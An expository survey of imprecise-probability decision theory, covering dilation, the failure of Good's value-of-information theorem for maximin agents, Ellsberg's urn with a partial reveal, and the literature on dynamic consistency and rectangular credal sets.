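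The businessman finds f, the payoff of buying minus the payoff of not buying, desirable given each result of the election, and concludes that f is desirable. This inference is axiom 5, which is why Zaffalon and Miranda link the sure-thing principle to conglomerability in non-causal settings in *The Sure Thing*. With only two possible winners, the inference follows from axiom 4, but it is an additional requirement when the agent considers infinitely many possible results. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) defines dynamic consistency in a way that has the same structure. If the agent will prefer one decision rule to another whatever it learns, it should prefer that rule before learning anything.

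The principle also adds a constraint for finite partitions if utility isn't linear. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, replace axioms 3 and 4 with a general rule for deriving new acceptable gambles from old ones. Under one of the weakest such rules, the agent is only required to accept a gamble if it is at least as good in every state as one it has already accepted. A businessman who followed this rule could agree to buy if one party won, and to buy if the other won, without being committed to buying outright. To get that commitment, he would need the sure-thing principle as an extra axiom. The sure-thing principle is easier to defend than axiom 4, because someone who can't afford to lose ten bets at once can still afford ten called-off bets of which only one will take effect.

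The sure-thing principle can fail when the agent's choice influences the event. Suppose a student gains 10 units of utility from passing an exam and loses 1 by studying. For either result, not studying leaves her better off by 1. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 80%, her expected utility is 7 if she studies and 2 if she doesn't. For causal settings, Zaffalon and Miranda derive the principle from coherence and a condition of causal independence, which the student's problem doesn't satisfy.

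### Which agents the axiom can bind

The argument for conglomerability from consistency over time covers only agents that fix their later commitments now, since others haven't made the infinitely many commitments the trader relies on. The agent must also be able to distinguish infinitely many observations, which no finite machine can do. A device that stores a reading in k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ readings. It may go on observing for ever, but whenever it trades it has received one of finitely many possible histories, so for such a machine axiom 5 follows from axiom 4.

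Suppose the agent with the coin can read values of X only up to 10 and otherwise sees "too large". It reads a number with probability 1023/2048 and then becomes certain that Y is larger. If it sees "too large", its probability that Y is larger falls to 1/1025. Weighted by their chances of occurring, these two probabilities average 1/2, so the trader no longer has a guaranteed profit.

A larger memory doesn't change the agent's view of the deal much. However many digits it can store, the agent gives a probability of slightly more than 1/2 to X being too large to read. An observer with any countably additive distribution for X disagrees, because under such a distribution the chance of an unreadable number approaches 0 as the memory grows. If the memory is large enough, the observer expects the agent to lose 0.3 almost every time, while the agent expects to gain nearly 0.15.

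The axiom therefore applies directly to idealised agents and to statistical models whose observations can take infinitely many values, such as exact measurements of length. A finite machine that runs an approximation of such a model can't violate the axiom. But if the model violates it in the way the coin example does, improving the machine's sensors will bring the machine closer to a loss in every case it can distinguish, and this problem can't be detected from the machine's own probabilities.

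## News that makes a belief less precise: dilation

The generalised Bayes rule keeps prisoner A safe from a sure loss, but it turns A's exact chance of 1/3 into an interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the guard gives. An event H dilates in this way, strictly speaking, when every message m that the agent might receive satisfies

L(H | m) < L(H) ≤ U(H) < U(H | m).

The agent can foresee this loss of precision. If it chooses by maximin, it may pay to avoid news that is free and true.

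### A coin and an unrelated proposition

Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. The agent knows nothing about a proposition p, except that it has no connection with the coin. Let t be the probability of p. The agent's credal set contains a distribution for every t from 0 to 1. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether p is true will say "same" if "heads" and p are both true or both false, and "different" otherwise.

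| Coin | p | Message | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | true | "same" | t/2 |
| Heads | false | "different" | (1 − t)/2 |
| Tails | true | "different" | t/2 |
| Tails | false | "same" | (1 − t)/2 |

The two rows for "same" add up to 1/2 for every t, so each message has probability 1/2. By Bayes's rule, the probability of heads after "same" is t/2 divided by 1/2, which is t. After "different" it is 1 − t. Since t can be anything from 0 to 1, either message widens the agent's probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1].

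Each distribution in the set behaves normally. If t is 0.9, the probability of heads rises to 0.9 after "same" and falls to 0.1 after "different", and the two average 1/2. The agent has difficulty because "same" is strong evidence for heads if p is probably true and equally strong evidence against heads if p is probably false.

Gong and Meng get the same interval for the coin in their story of the boxer and the wrestler. They leave open whether the coin and the fight are connected, so some distributions give probability 0 to the message that the two results agree. The usual form of the generalised Bayes rule then doesn't apply, and they first have to discard those distributions. Making p independent of the coin avoids this complication.

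### A ticket on heads

A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.40. Before the friend speaks, buying it has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 under every distribution, so a maximin agent buys. After either message, the expected value could be as low as −0.40, so the agent declines and gets 0.

Suppose the agent can buy the ticket only after the friend's turn to speak, but can pay the friend to keep quiet. A sophisticated maximin agent predicts that it will decline the ticket if it hears a message and buy it if it doesn't. It will therefore pay up to 0.10 for silence.

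The table gives the expected values of the agent's plans for three values of t.

| Plan | t = 0 | t = 1/2 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy after either message | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Buy only after "same" | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Buy only after "different" | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the message arrives, the agent judges the first plan best. If it updates on the message and then chooses by maximin, it carries out the last plan, which is worse than the first under every distribution in its credal set.

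An agent with a single value of t would have no reason to pay to avoid the news. If t is between 0.4 and 0.6, it buys after either message, so the news is worth nothing. If t is 0.9, it buys only after "same", with an expected gain of 0.25, so the news is worth 0.15. The news is worth most, 0.20, when t is 0 or 1. The agent that holds the whole set of distributions will pay 0.10 to avoid the news, even though the news doesn't have negative value under any of them.

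### The step that fails in Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single distribution never expects to do worse by hearing free news before it decides. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with this result, which they also credit to Frank Ramsey. The theorem assumes that the agent conditions on the news and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. (*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to one way of updating on uncertain evidence.)

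The proof has two steps. Write E(a) for the expected value of option a and P(m) for the probability of message m. Then

maxₐ E(a) = maxₐ Σₘ P(m) E(a | m) ≤ Σₘ P(m) maxₐ E(a | m).

The left side is the value of deciding without the news, and the right side is the value of deciding after it. The equality follows from the law of total probability. The inequality holds because an agent that chooses separately after each message can still choose the same option after every message.

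For a maximin agent, the second step still works, but the first fails. The smallest expected value of buying the ticket is 0.10 at the start but −0.40 after either message, so the later values average −0.40 rather than 0.10. The later worst cases use t = 0 after "same" and t = 1 after "different", while the initial worst case has to use one value of t for both. In general, the average of the later worst cases can be lower than the initial worst case but never higher. Being free to decline after each message raises the agent's worst case from −0.40 to 0, which is still below 0.10.

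### When beliefs dilate

In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) worked out when dilation happens, based on how the message and the event are correlated under different distributions in the set.

Dilation requires the agent to leave open whether the message counts for the event, against it or neither. Suppose H strictly dilates, and take a distribution that gives H the lowest probability after message m. This probability is below L(H), so it is also below the probability that the same distribution gave H at the start. Under this distribution, m is evidence against H. By the same reasoning, m is evidence for H under some other distribution. If the credal set is convex, some mixture of the two makes m and H independent.

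A sufficient condition for H to strictly dilate is that every message is evidence against H under some distribution that gives H its lowest initial probability, and evidence for H under some distribution that gives H its highest. In the coin example, every distribution gives heads probability 1/2, so the condition holds if t can take values both below and above 1/2.

Dilation therefore doesn't require complete ignorance about p. If t runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the probability of heads dilates to that interval, although the agent still buys the ticket because 0.45 is above 0.40. But if t runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of heads doesn't dilate. It moves to between 0.6 and 0.9 after "same" and to between 0.1 and 0.4 after "different". Collecting more data doesn't always prevent dilation, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that it appears asymptotically in certain robust Bayesian models.

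These conditions support the argument that the most startling examples are harmless. In the coin example, the friend's message is about the coin as well as p, and "same" is independent of heads only if t is exactly 1/2. The example seems absurd because p itself has nothing to do with the coin, which makes the message seem irrelevant to heads. But an agent that is certain the message is irrelevant has to discard every other value of t, and then its probability of heads stays at 1/2.

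In an example from Gong and Meng, dilation even looks sensible. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial in which one of them, chosen at random, gets treatment I and the other gets treatment II. Before the assignment, Oreta has a 1/2 chance of improving more than Tang. Once the agent learns who gets which treatment, Oreta's chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The 1/2 came from the random assignment and required no knowledge of the treatments. After the assignment, Oreta's chance depends on which treatment is better, and the agent never knew that.

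This justifies the change in belief, but not paying to avoid the news. The agent knew from the start that its 1/2 came from the random assignment, and that a bet at good odds before the assignment would be the same bet afterwards.

### An adversary who chooses before or after the news

Maximin agents act as if an opponent were choosing the distribution. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) found that the right response to news can depend on what such an opponent knows. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, they define two zero-sum games between an agent and a bookie.

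1. In the first game, the bookie chooses a distribution from the credal set. Both players then see the message, and the agent acts.
2. In the second game, both players see the message first. The bookie then chooses any distribution in the set that gives the message positive probability, and the agent acts.

In the first game with the coin, the bookie's best choice is a t near 1/2, which makes the message useless to the agent. The agent buys after either message and expects to gain 0.10. In the second game, the bookie can choose t = 0 after "same" and t = 1 after "different". The coin is then certain to have landed tails, so the agent should decline.

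Grünwald and Halpern prove that the plan a maximin agent judges best at the start is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and that updating by conditioning and then choosing by maximin is an equilibrium strategy in the second. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency if the agent keeps to one game. In the first game the agent should buy both before and after the message, while in the second it should expect from the start to decline. Hearing the message can harm the agent in the second game because the bookie hears it too and may make better use of it.

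The first game seems to fit the coin better, because p is already true or false when the friend speaks and nobody can change its probability in response to the message. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that real agents rarely face a bookie and are only preparing for the worst. An agent that has just heard "same" may still object that, for all it knows, the ticket is worthless. In the first game, one can reply that any value of t that makes the ticket worthless after "same" would have made it a sure winner after "different". This won't reassure an agent that considers only what can still happen, because the friend can no longer say "different".

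The two games lead to the same decisions if the credal set is rectangular. Grünwald and Halpern prove that every rule that is best after conditioning is then also best at the start. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation positive probability. Rectangularity isn't necessary for the first result, since the assessments at the start and after conditioning can also agree when the message is only the result of a separate coin toss that is irrelevant under each distribution.

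Making the coin's credal set rectangular makes the agent consistent, but only by discarding its knowledge that the coin is fair. The enlarged set has to include the distribution with t = 0 after "same" and t = 1 after "different", under which the coin always lands tails. The agent's initial probability of heads then ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent refuses the ticket from the beginning.

### Ignoring information

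The plan of buying after either message ignores the news. Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which some such plan is best at the start. The condition is that, for any probabilities the agent allows for the states that affect its payoff, its credal set also contains a distribution with those same probabilities under which the observation is irrelevant to those states. Under that distribution, no plan that responds to the observation can do better than the best fixed action, which limits what any plan can guarantee. In the coin example, the observation is irrelevant when t = 1/2.

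*When Ignorance is Bliss* gives the example of a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. The doctor knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some areas but doesn't know which or by how much. Suppose 10% of such patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong 10% of the time. If the doctor conditions on the address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the address is. If every wrong diagnosis is equally bad, the maximin response is then to choose a diagnosis by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time under every distribution.

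Replacing the set with a uniform prior doesn't always help. Suppose 45% of patients have tuberculosis and there are two neighbourhoods. The doctor's only previous patient came from the first neighbourhood and had tuberculosis, and the new patient comes from there too. With a uniform prior on how common each address is among patients with each disease, Grünwald and Halpern's formula gives the new patient a 52% chance of tuberculosis, so the doctor switches the diagnosis to tuberculosis because of one earlier case. If the address is in fact irrelevant, this raises the chance of error from 45% to 55%. With more data, the Bayesian doctor does almost as well in the worst case as one who ignores addresses, and much better in most other cases.

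Sometimes neither conditioning on the news nor ignoring it is best. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. The contestant knows nothing about how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Suppose the loss is 1.1 for a mistaken switch and 1 for a mistaken refusal to switch. The figures below follow from Grünwald and Halpern's formulas.

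| Policy | Probability of switching | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan at the start | 1 | 0.37 |
| Condition, then minimise the worst case | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Ignore which door the host opened | 0 | 0.67 |

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* extends this standard to update rules that produce sets of probabilities. Such a rule is calibrated if, for each set it can produce, the agent would get the same set by conditioning only on the fact that one of the observations leading to it occurred.

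Conditioning on the friend's message fails this test. It gives the interval from 0 to 1 after either message, so the two messages belong in the same group. But learning only that the friend said one or the other leaves the probability of heads at exactly 1/2. A forecaster who announced "anywhere from 0 to 1" every day would be hiding a known frequency of 1/2. Ignoring the message passes the test because it keeps the probability of heads at 1/2.

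Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because an agent that knows nothing about Y except that it always equals X could ignore X, keep every probability for Y, and still be calibrated. Grünwald and Halpern therefore also require that no other calibrated rule give narrower sets. If the credal set is convex, every rule that meets this stricter standard groups the observations and conditions on the group. Ordinary conditioning puts each observation in its own group, and ignoring the news puts them all in one. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning meets the standard.

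These results favour ignoring the friend if the agent will face many similar bets with fair coins. They are less decisive for a single bet, where the agent may care more about what "same" indicates this time than about how often coins land heads across all messages.

### Decision rules that permit or require avoiding evidence

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) ask how to reconcile the attractive claims that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. They show that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. How bad this is depends on the rule and on how the agent plans.

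A sophisticated maximin agent must pay for silence when the price is below 0.10. Under maximality, the agent may buy or decline the ticket after either message, because the ticket's expected value then ranges from −0.40 to 0.60. Suppose silence costs 0.05. If the agent is sure it will buy whatever the message, paying for silence leaves it 0.05 worse off in every state. If it is sure it will decline, paying raises its expected value by 0.05 under every distribution. If it would buy only after "same", neither paying nor listening is better under every distribution. An agent that can't predict which of its permitted choices it will make may therefore listen or pay.

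*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* resolves this by preferring rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to do so, which favours maximality over maximin. But the permission can still leave the agent worse off, because if it pays 0.05 and then buys, it does worse in every state than if it had listened and bought.

In Elga's case, an agent could avoid a similar failure by remembering that it had refused the first bet. Memory alone doesn't help here, because the agent hears only one message and the mistake is to be disposed to decline after both. Declining after the message it hears isn't a mistake by itself, since the plans that buy after only one message are not beaten under every distribution. To avoid the mistake, the agent has to decide in advance what it will do after each message and keep to that plan, even though it will hear only one of them. An agent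 that is certain it will follow its best initial plan has no reason to pay to avoid hearing the message.

Dilation also leaves part of the agent's later judgment intact. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that agents with coherent imprecise beliefs defer to their informed selves in a sense he calls S-Trust, which he counts as a way of valuing evidence. The gambles that a generalised Bayes agent accepts after a message are safe by its earlier standards, which is why prisoner A avoided a sure loss. In the coin example, the agent is harmed only by refusing gambles.

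### The value of information over a credal set

Analysts who advise on medical research often calculate how much a study would improve a treatment decision. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) distinguishes two quantities they could be calculating when the evidence supports a credal set.

- The rule-specific value fixes a decision rule, such as maximin. It is the value of the best plan that can respond to the information, minus the value of the best single action without it.
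- The fixed-measure envelope is the range of the ordinary Bayesian value of the information as the distribution varies over the credal set.

For the friend's message, the envelope runs from 0 to 0.20. The rule-specific value under maximin is 0, because the best plan is to buy after either message, and buying is worth 0.10 with or without the news. The sophisticated agent instead assigns the message a value of −0.10.

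Iskandar proves that the maximin value is never negative if the available plans include those that ignore the signal. Without such plans, it can be negative. In his example, doing nothing is worth 0, but every plan that responds differently to the two signals has a smallest expected value of −1/2, so the information is worth −1/2. The sophisticated agent with the ticket has a similar problem. It could ignore the friend, but it predicts that it won't, so its best plan is effectively unavailable.

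Perfect information, which reveals the state, always has a non-negative value under maximin. The agent then knows the payoff of every action, so its choice no longer depends on which distribution is right. If the friend showed the agent the coin, the agent would buy only on heads, for an expected payoff of 0.30, and the information would be worth 0.20.

Even for perfect information, the maximin value can lie outside the envelope. Suppose one action yields 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, the other does the reverse, and the credal set contains every distribution. A Bayesian assigns perfect information a value between 0 and 1, depending on the distribution. A maximin agent can guarantee only −1 without the information and 1 with it, so it values the information at 2. The excess disappears if the agent may choose its action by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected payoff of 0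 under every distribution. Iskandar excludes such mixtures unless the analyst adds them, because health systems often can't randomise treatments.

He applies both quantities to a model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The model combines three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality into twelve distributions. The credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.

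| Value of perfect information | Per patient |
|---|---|
| Under the reference distribution | £329 |
| Lowest in the credal set | £84 |
| Highest among the twelve distributions | £349 |
| Highest in the credal set | £514 |
| Maximin value | £189 |

The lowest value always occurs at one of the original distributions, but the highest may occur at a mixture, so checking only the twelve originals could miss it. Here the highest value occurs at a mixture under which the new treatment and standard care are equally good, which is where learning the truth helps most. Which treatment is preferred also depends on the distribution. If a funder requires research to be worth at least £50 per patient, more research is justified under every distribution in the set. At £800 it is justified under none, and at £250 it is justified under the reference distribution but not under some others.

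Iskandar argues that the maximin value of a study that gives only partial information can't be negative in practice, because a health authority is always free not to act on inconclusive results. This is true if the authority decides before the study how it will respond to each result. But if it waits to decide until it has updated its credal set on the results, and then applies maximin afresh, it may abandon a treatment it had good reason to keep, as the agent abandons the ticket.

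## An Ellsberg urn with a partial reveal

A maximin agent may abandon its plan even when the news doesn't dilate any of its beliefs. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. Red has probability 1/3, black has an unknown probability b from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − b.

Ellsberg considered two choices. In the first, a person bets on red or on black. In the second, the person makes the same choice, but yellow also pays. A winning bet pays 1.

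| Bet | Expected value | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A maximin agent chooses red in the first problem and "black or yellow" in the second, and many people do the same. Economists call this preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion". No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite.

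Now suppose someone announces whether the ball is yellow before the agent has to choose between red and black. If the ball is yellow, the choice makes no difference, so the agent's possible plans are the same bets as before. In the second problem, planning to bet on black is worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red could be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

If the announcer says "not yellow", Bayes's rule gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + b), where b is the prior probability of black. This is 1/3 if all 60 non-red balls are black and 1 if none are. The lower probability is therefore 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent switches to red.

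Before the reveal, the payoff on yellow hedged against a shortage of black balls. Each missing black ball meant one more yellow ball, so the agent's chance of winning was 2/3 whatever the mixture. After "not yellow", nothing offsets a shortage of black balls. No event dilates, because dilation requires an event's probability interval to widen under every possible message, and "yellow" would settle the ball's colour.

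This switch leaves a myopic agent worse off in every state than if it had kept its original bet. Suppose it starts with a bet on "red or yellow" and pays 0.1 to exchange it for a bet on "black or yellow". If it then hears "not yellow", it pays another 0.1 to exchange its bet on black for a bet on red.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps "red or yellow" throughout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes both exchanges when offered | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

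### Two problems with the same ending

Once the agent has heard "not yellow", it has the same evidence and the same two bets, with the same payoffs, in both problems. If its choice depends only on what can still happen, it must choose the same bet in both. But at the start it wanted to bet on red in one problem and black in the other. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, conclude that no theory implying backward induction can produce Ellsberg's choices here.

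Maximum-likelihood updating, an alternative to the generalised Bayes rule, moves the reversal from the second problem to the first. It keeps only the distributions that made the news most probable. After the agent learns "not yellow", only the distribution with no yellow balls remains, under which red has probability 1/3 and black 2/3. The agent then bets on black in the second problem, as planned, but also in the first, where it had planned to bet on red. Dempster's rule gives the same result.

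Peter Hammond's 1988 argument for expected utility rules out Ellsberg's pattern. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, explain that Hammond takes choices in decision trees as basic and derives preferences from them. He requires an agent to choose the same way in any two trees that offer the same consequences. This requirement applies to the part of a tree that remains after the agent learns something, so the payoff on yellow can't matter once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow. It also applies to whole trees, so it can't matter whether the agent commits in advance or chooses along the way. Hammond's principle therefore includes both narrow consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and an agent with imprecise beliefs can reject either one.

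Mark Machina argued in 1989 for rejecting consequentialism. He considered agents whose preferences are not separable across events, meaning that what they would get if one event happened affects how they rank their options if it doesn't. In the urn, the payoff on yellow affects how the agent ranks red and black. Dropping the yellow branch and evaluating the rest as a new problem therefore assumes a separability that the agent's preferences lack. Machina held that the agent should keep counting the risk it has already borne, which lets it carry out its plan.

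In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton dropped Savage's sure-thing principle but kept dynamic consistency. They found that the agent's choices must still reflect a single probability distribution, although the agent need not maximise expected utility. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that such results define dynamic consistency more strongly than necessary. The agent's choices need not reflect a single distribution if its update depends on its plan, or if it requires consistency only for the announcements it expects.

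The agent can also give up completeness, the assumption that it ranks every pair of bets. In both problems, betting on black instead of red changes the expected value by b − 1/3, which may be negative or positive. Under maximality the agent may therefore choose either colour in either problem, both before and after the news, so it doesn't have to change its plan. But it also lacks the preference for known odds that Ellsberg's example was meant to capture. Unless the agent remembers its earlier choices, maximality also permits it to pay for both exchanges in the table above.

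Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the agent doesn't have to give up anything, because standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and a better formalisation removes the conflict. Such a reformulation can change only which of the agent's earlier preferences its later choices have to match, so the calculations for the urn stay the same.

### Making the set rectangular

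Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both principles and restrict the credal set instead. Suppose the agent will hear one of two messages, F or G. Its credal set is rectangular if, for any distributions m, p and p′ in the set, it also contains the distribution

m(F) × p(· | F) + m(G) × p′(· | G).

This takes the message probabilities from m, the beliefs after F from p, and the beliefs after G from p′. With more stages, the same condition applies at each stage.

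Their theorem concerns agents that choose by maximin at every point and consider only what can still happen. Under further technical conditions, such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its credal set is rectangular and it updates by the generalised Bayes rule. They see this as the counterpart of the familiar result that an expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes's rule.

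Adding the missing combinations makes any credal set rectangular. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" both range from 1/3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives a probability of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1.

No possible urn gives either extreme. The 1/9 combines the message probability from an urn with no black balls and the conditional probability from an urn with 60 black balls. The 1 combines the message probability from an urn with no yellow balls and the conditional probability from an urn with no black balls, as if all 90 balls were red.

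| Bet | Smallest value, original set | Smallest value, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers red in both problems, before and after the announcement. It can compute each value by working backwards. For example, "black or yellow" is worth 1 after "yellow" and 0 after "not yellow". In the worst case "not yellow" is certain, so the bet is worth 0 at the start. The agent no longer switches, but only because it no longer prefers "black or yellow" at the start, even though it was told that 60 of the 90 balls would win that bet.

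The same reversal occurs with less extreme uncertainty. In Epstein and Schneider's version, the probability of the second colour is between 1/6 and 1/2. The smallest rectangular set then lets the probability of red vary from 1/5 to 5/9. The guaranteed probability of winning the bet corresponding to "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/9, below the 1/2 guaranteed by "red or yellow".

No rectangular set can produce both of Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the probability of red after "not yellow" runs from r to R. With a rectangular set, the agent prefers red in the first problem only if r is greater than 1 − R, and "black or yellow" in the second only if r is less than 1 − R. An agent with a rectangular set also can't be both imprecise and certain that red has probability 1/3. If the set contained two different probabilities for "not yellow", it would combine each with the same conditional probability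 of red, and the two products couldn't both be 1/3. The same argument applies to two conditional probabilities, so the set would have to contain a single distribution.

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for this urn. They distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set of distributions that represents its preferences. The set representing its preferences may include the results of the agent's reasoning, such as backward induction. An agent can therefore have the range from 1/9 to 1 without doubting that there are 30 red balls. This makes the range less strange as a description of belief, but the agent still turns down a known 2/3 chance of winning for a bet whose chance might be only 1/3.

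In other settings, a rectangular set is the natural starting point. Suppose a price moves up or down by one unit each day, and an investor thinks the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 every day, whatever happened before. The investor's beliefs are already about single steps, and any combination of daily probabilities in that range is allowed. Engineers often make the same assumption when they plan for machines under uncertainty, partly because it simplifies the computation.

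Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the announcer revealed whether the ball was red, Ellsberg's original set would already be rectangular, because red has probability 1/3 under every distribution in the set and, given "not red", black can have any probability from 0 to 1. The set that is rectangular for the yellow announcement is not rectangular for the red one. An agent therefore has to know which color the announcement will be about before it can build a rectangular set.

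### Information the agent was given

A rectangular set may include distributions that contradict the known number of red balls in the urn. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, in *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, study agents that receive a set of distributions as objective but imprecise information and then form their own credal set. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's set to be rectangular, even if the objective set isn't. The agent may therefore adopt distributions outside the objective set, provided they assign zero probability to states that the information rules out.

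Under additional axioms, they show that the agent's set must lie within the rectangular hull of the information, the smallest rectangular set containing it, which limits how far the agent can depart from what it was told. In the urn, the agent could use the whole hull, with red anywhere from 1/9 to 1, or a smaller rectangular set inside it. It could also settle on a single distribution, such as the one with 30 balls of each colour, which agrees with the information but is precise.

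In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) asks when a statistician may condition on data and then apply maximin. He proves that this procedure is equivalent to evaluating plans in advance with the rectangular hull of the statistician's original credal set. The hull can imply beliefs about the quantity of interest that the original set excluded. Lim considers this a serious fault, because choosing a decision criterion shouldn't change what the statistician is uncertain about.

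In his example, a regulator has to decide whether to approve a policy. Its effect in a study population is −2 or 2, each with probability 1/2, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The regulator believes that the expected effect in the target population is 0, so approving the policy whatever the study finds is worth 0 in advance. Suppose the study reveals the effect in the study population exactly. If it finds −2, the expected effect in the target population could be as low as −3, and if it finds 2, as low as 1. These worst cases average −1, so they can't both hold if the overall expected effect is 0. If the study is right only with probability p, the average is −(2p − 1), so a more informative study makes the discrepancy larger.

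Lim requires the average of the updated sets to equal the original set, a condition he calls Aumann plausibility. It generalises the rule that a Bayesian's expected later belief equals the present one. He proves that if all distributions in the credal set give the data the same probabilities, the condition holds exactly when the set has what he calls partially identified ambiguity. This means that each group of parameter values that can't be told apart using the data has its own set of conditional distributions, and the credal set contains every way of combining them.

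This theorem does not cover Ellsberg's urn with the yellow announcement, because the probability of "not yellow" is uncertain. An urn with 30 yellow balls and 60 that are each red or black does meet the condition. "Not yellow" then has probability 2/3 under every distribution, and the agent knows nothing about how this 2/3 divides between red and black. Conditioning and then combining the results therefore adds no new distributions. Lim recommends conditioning before applying maximin only in cases of this kind. Otherwise he treats the plan that is best in advance as the benchmark, although the agent may not want to carry it out after seeing the data.

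### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, as Machina recommended, and look for an update that makes the agent want to carry out its plan. They require only that the plan chosen at the start remain optimal among the available plans that give the same payoffs on the branches now excluded. The agent applies Bayes's rule to some of its distributions and discards the rest. Which ones it keeps depends on the plan it chose and the options it had.

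They assume that the agent can randomise. After "not yellow", tossing a coin to choose between red and black is worth 1/2 under every distribution, so the agent will keep to a bet only if the bet is worth at least 1/2. (For the same reason, a generalised Bayes agent that can toss a coin would abandon its plan in both problems.)

- In the first problem, where the agent planned to bet on red, it may keep only the distributions with at most 30 black balls. The probability of red is then between 1/2 and 1.
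- In the second problem, where it planned to bet on black, it may keep only those with at least 30 black balls. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1/2.

Hanany and Klibanoff show that the update must depend on the plan by adding a third option. Without one, a single distribution with exactly 30 black balls would work in both problems. In the present urn, the third option could be a sure 0.6 after "not yellow". Before the announcement, this option is worth as little as 0.2 in the first problem and 0.6 in the second, so the original plans are still best. To keep to them after the announcement, the agent must value the planned bet at 0.6 or more. This requires assuming at most 20 black balls in the first problem and at least 45 in the second, and no distribution satisfies both conditions.

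Their rules were the first to combine Ellsberg's choices with dynamic consistency for every event that has positive probability under all the agent's distributions. One of the rules discards as few distributions as possible. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) extends the approach from maximin to other models of ambiguity aversion. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps an agent to its plan by accounting for payoffs on excluded branches.

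Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's robust control models depend on the plan similarly. According to Epstein and Schneider, these models start from all distributions within a given distance of a reference model. After each observation, they reset the permitted distance using the distribution that was worst for the chosen plan. The agent therefore never prefers an alternative to that plan, although its comparisons between other plans may be inconsistent.

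Unlike a resolute agent, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent never has to act against its updated beliefs, because it updates in a way that makes the plan look best. However, its updated set then reflects more than its evidence about the urn. Suppose the sure 0.6 is available and two such agents start with the same beliefs and hear the same message. One would believe there are at most 20 black balls and the other that there are at least 45, even though they differ only in what they would have received if the ball had been yellow.

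### Planning around the switch

An agent can instead accept that it will change its mind. Marciano Siniscalchi's theory of dynamic choice keeps consequentialism and has the agent plan like the sophisticated agents in earlier examples. In the second problem, the agent predicts that it will bet on red after "not yellow", so it treats "black or yellow" as unavailable and values its position at 1/3.

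If this agent could commit to black before the announcement, it would have a bet worth 2/3, so it will pay up to 1/3 for a binding commitment. Like the agent with the ticket on heads, it will also pay to avoid free news, here up to 1/3.

### Whether Ellsberg's choices are rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider such results a reason to reject ambiguity aversion as a standard of rational choice. They argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent can be accused of sensitivity to sunk costs, since it bets on black because of a payment it can no longer receive, and the sophisticated agent can be accused of aversion to information.

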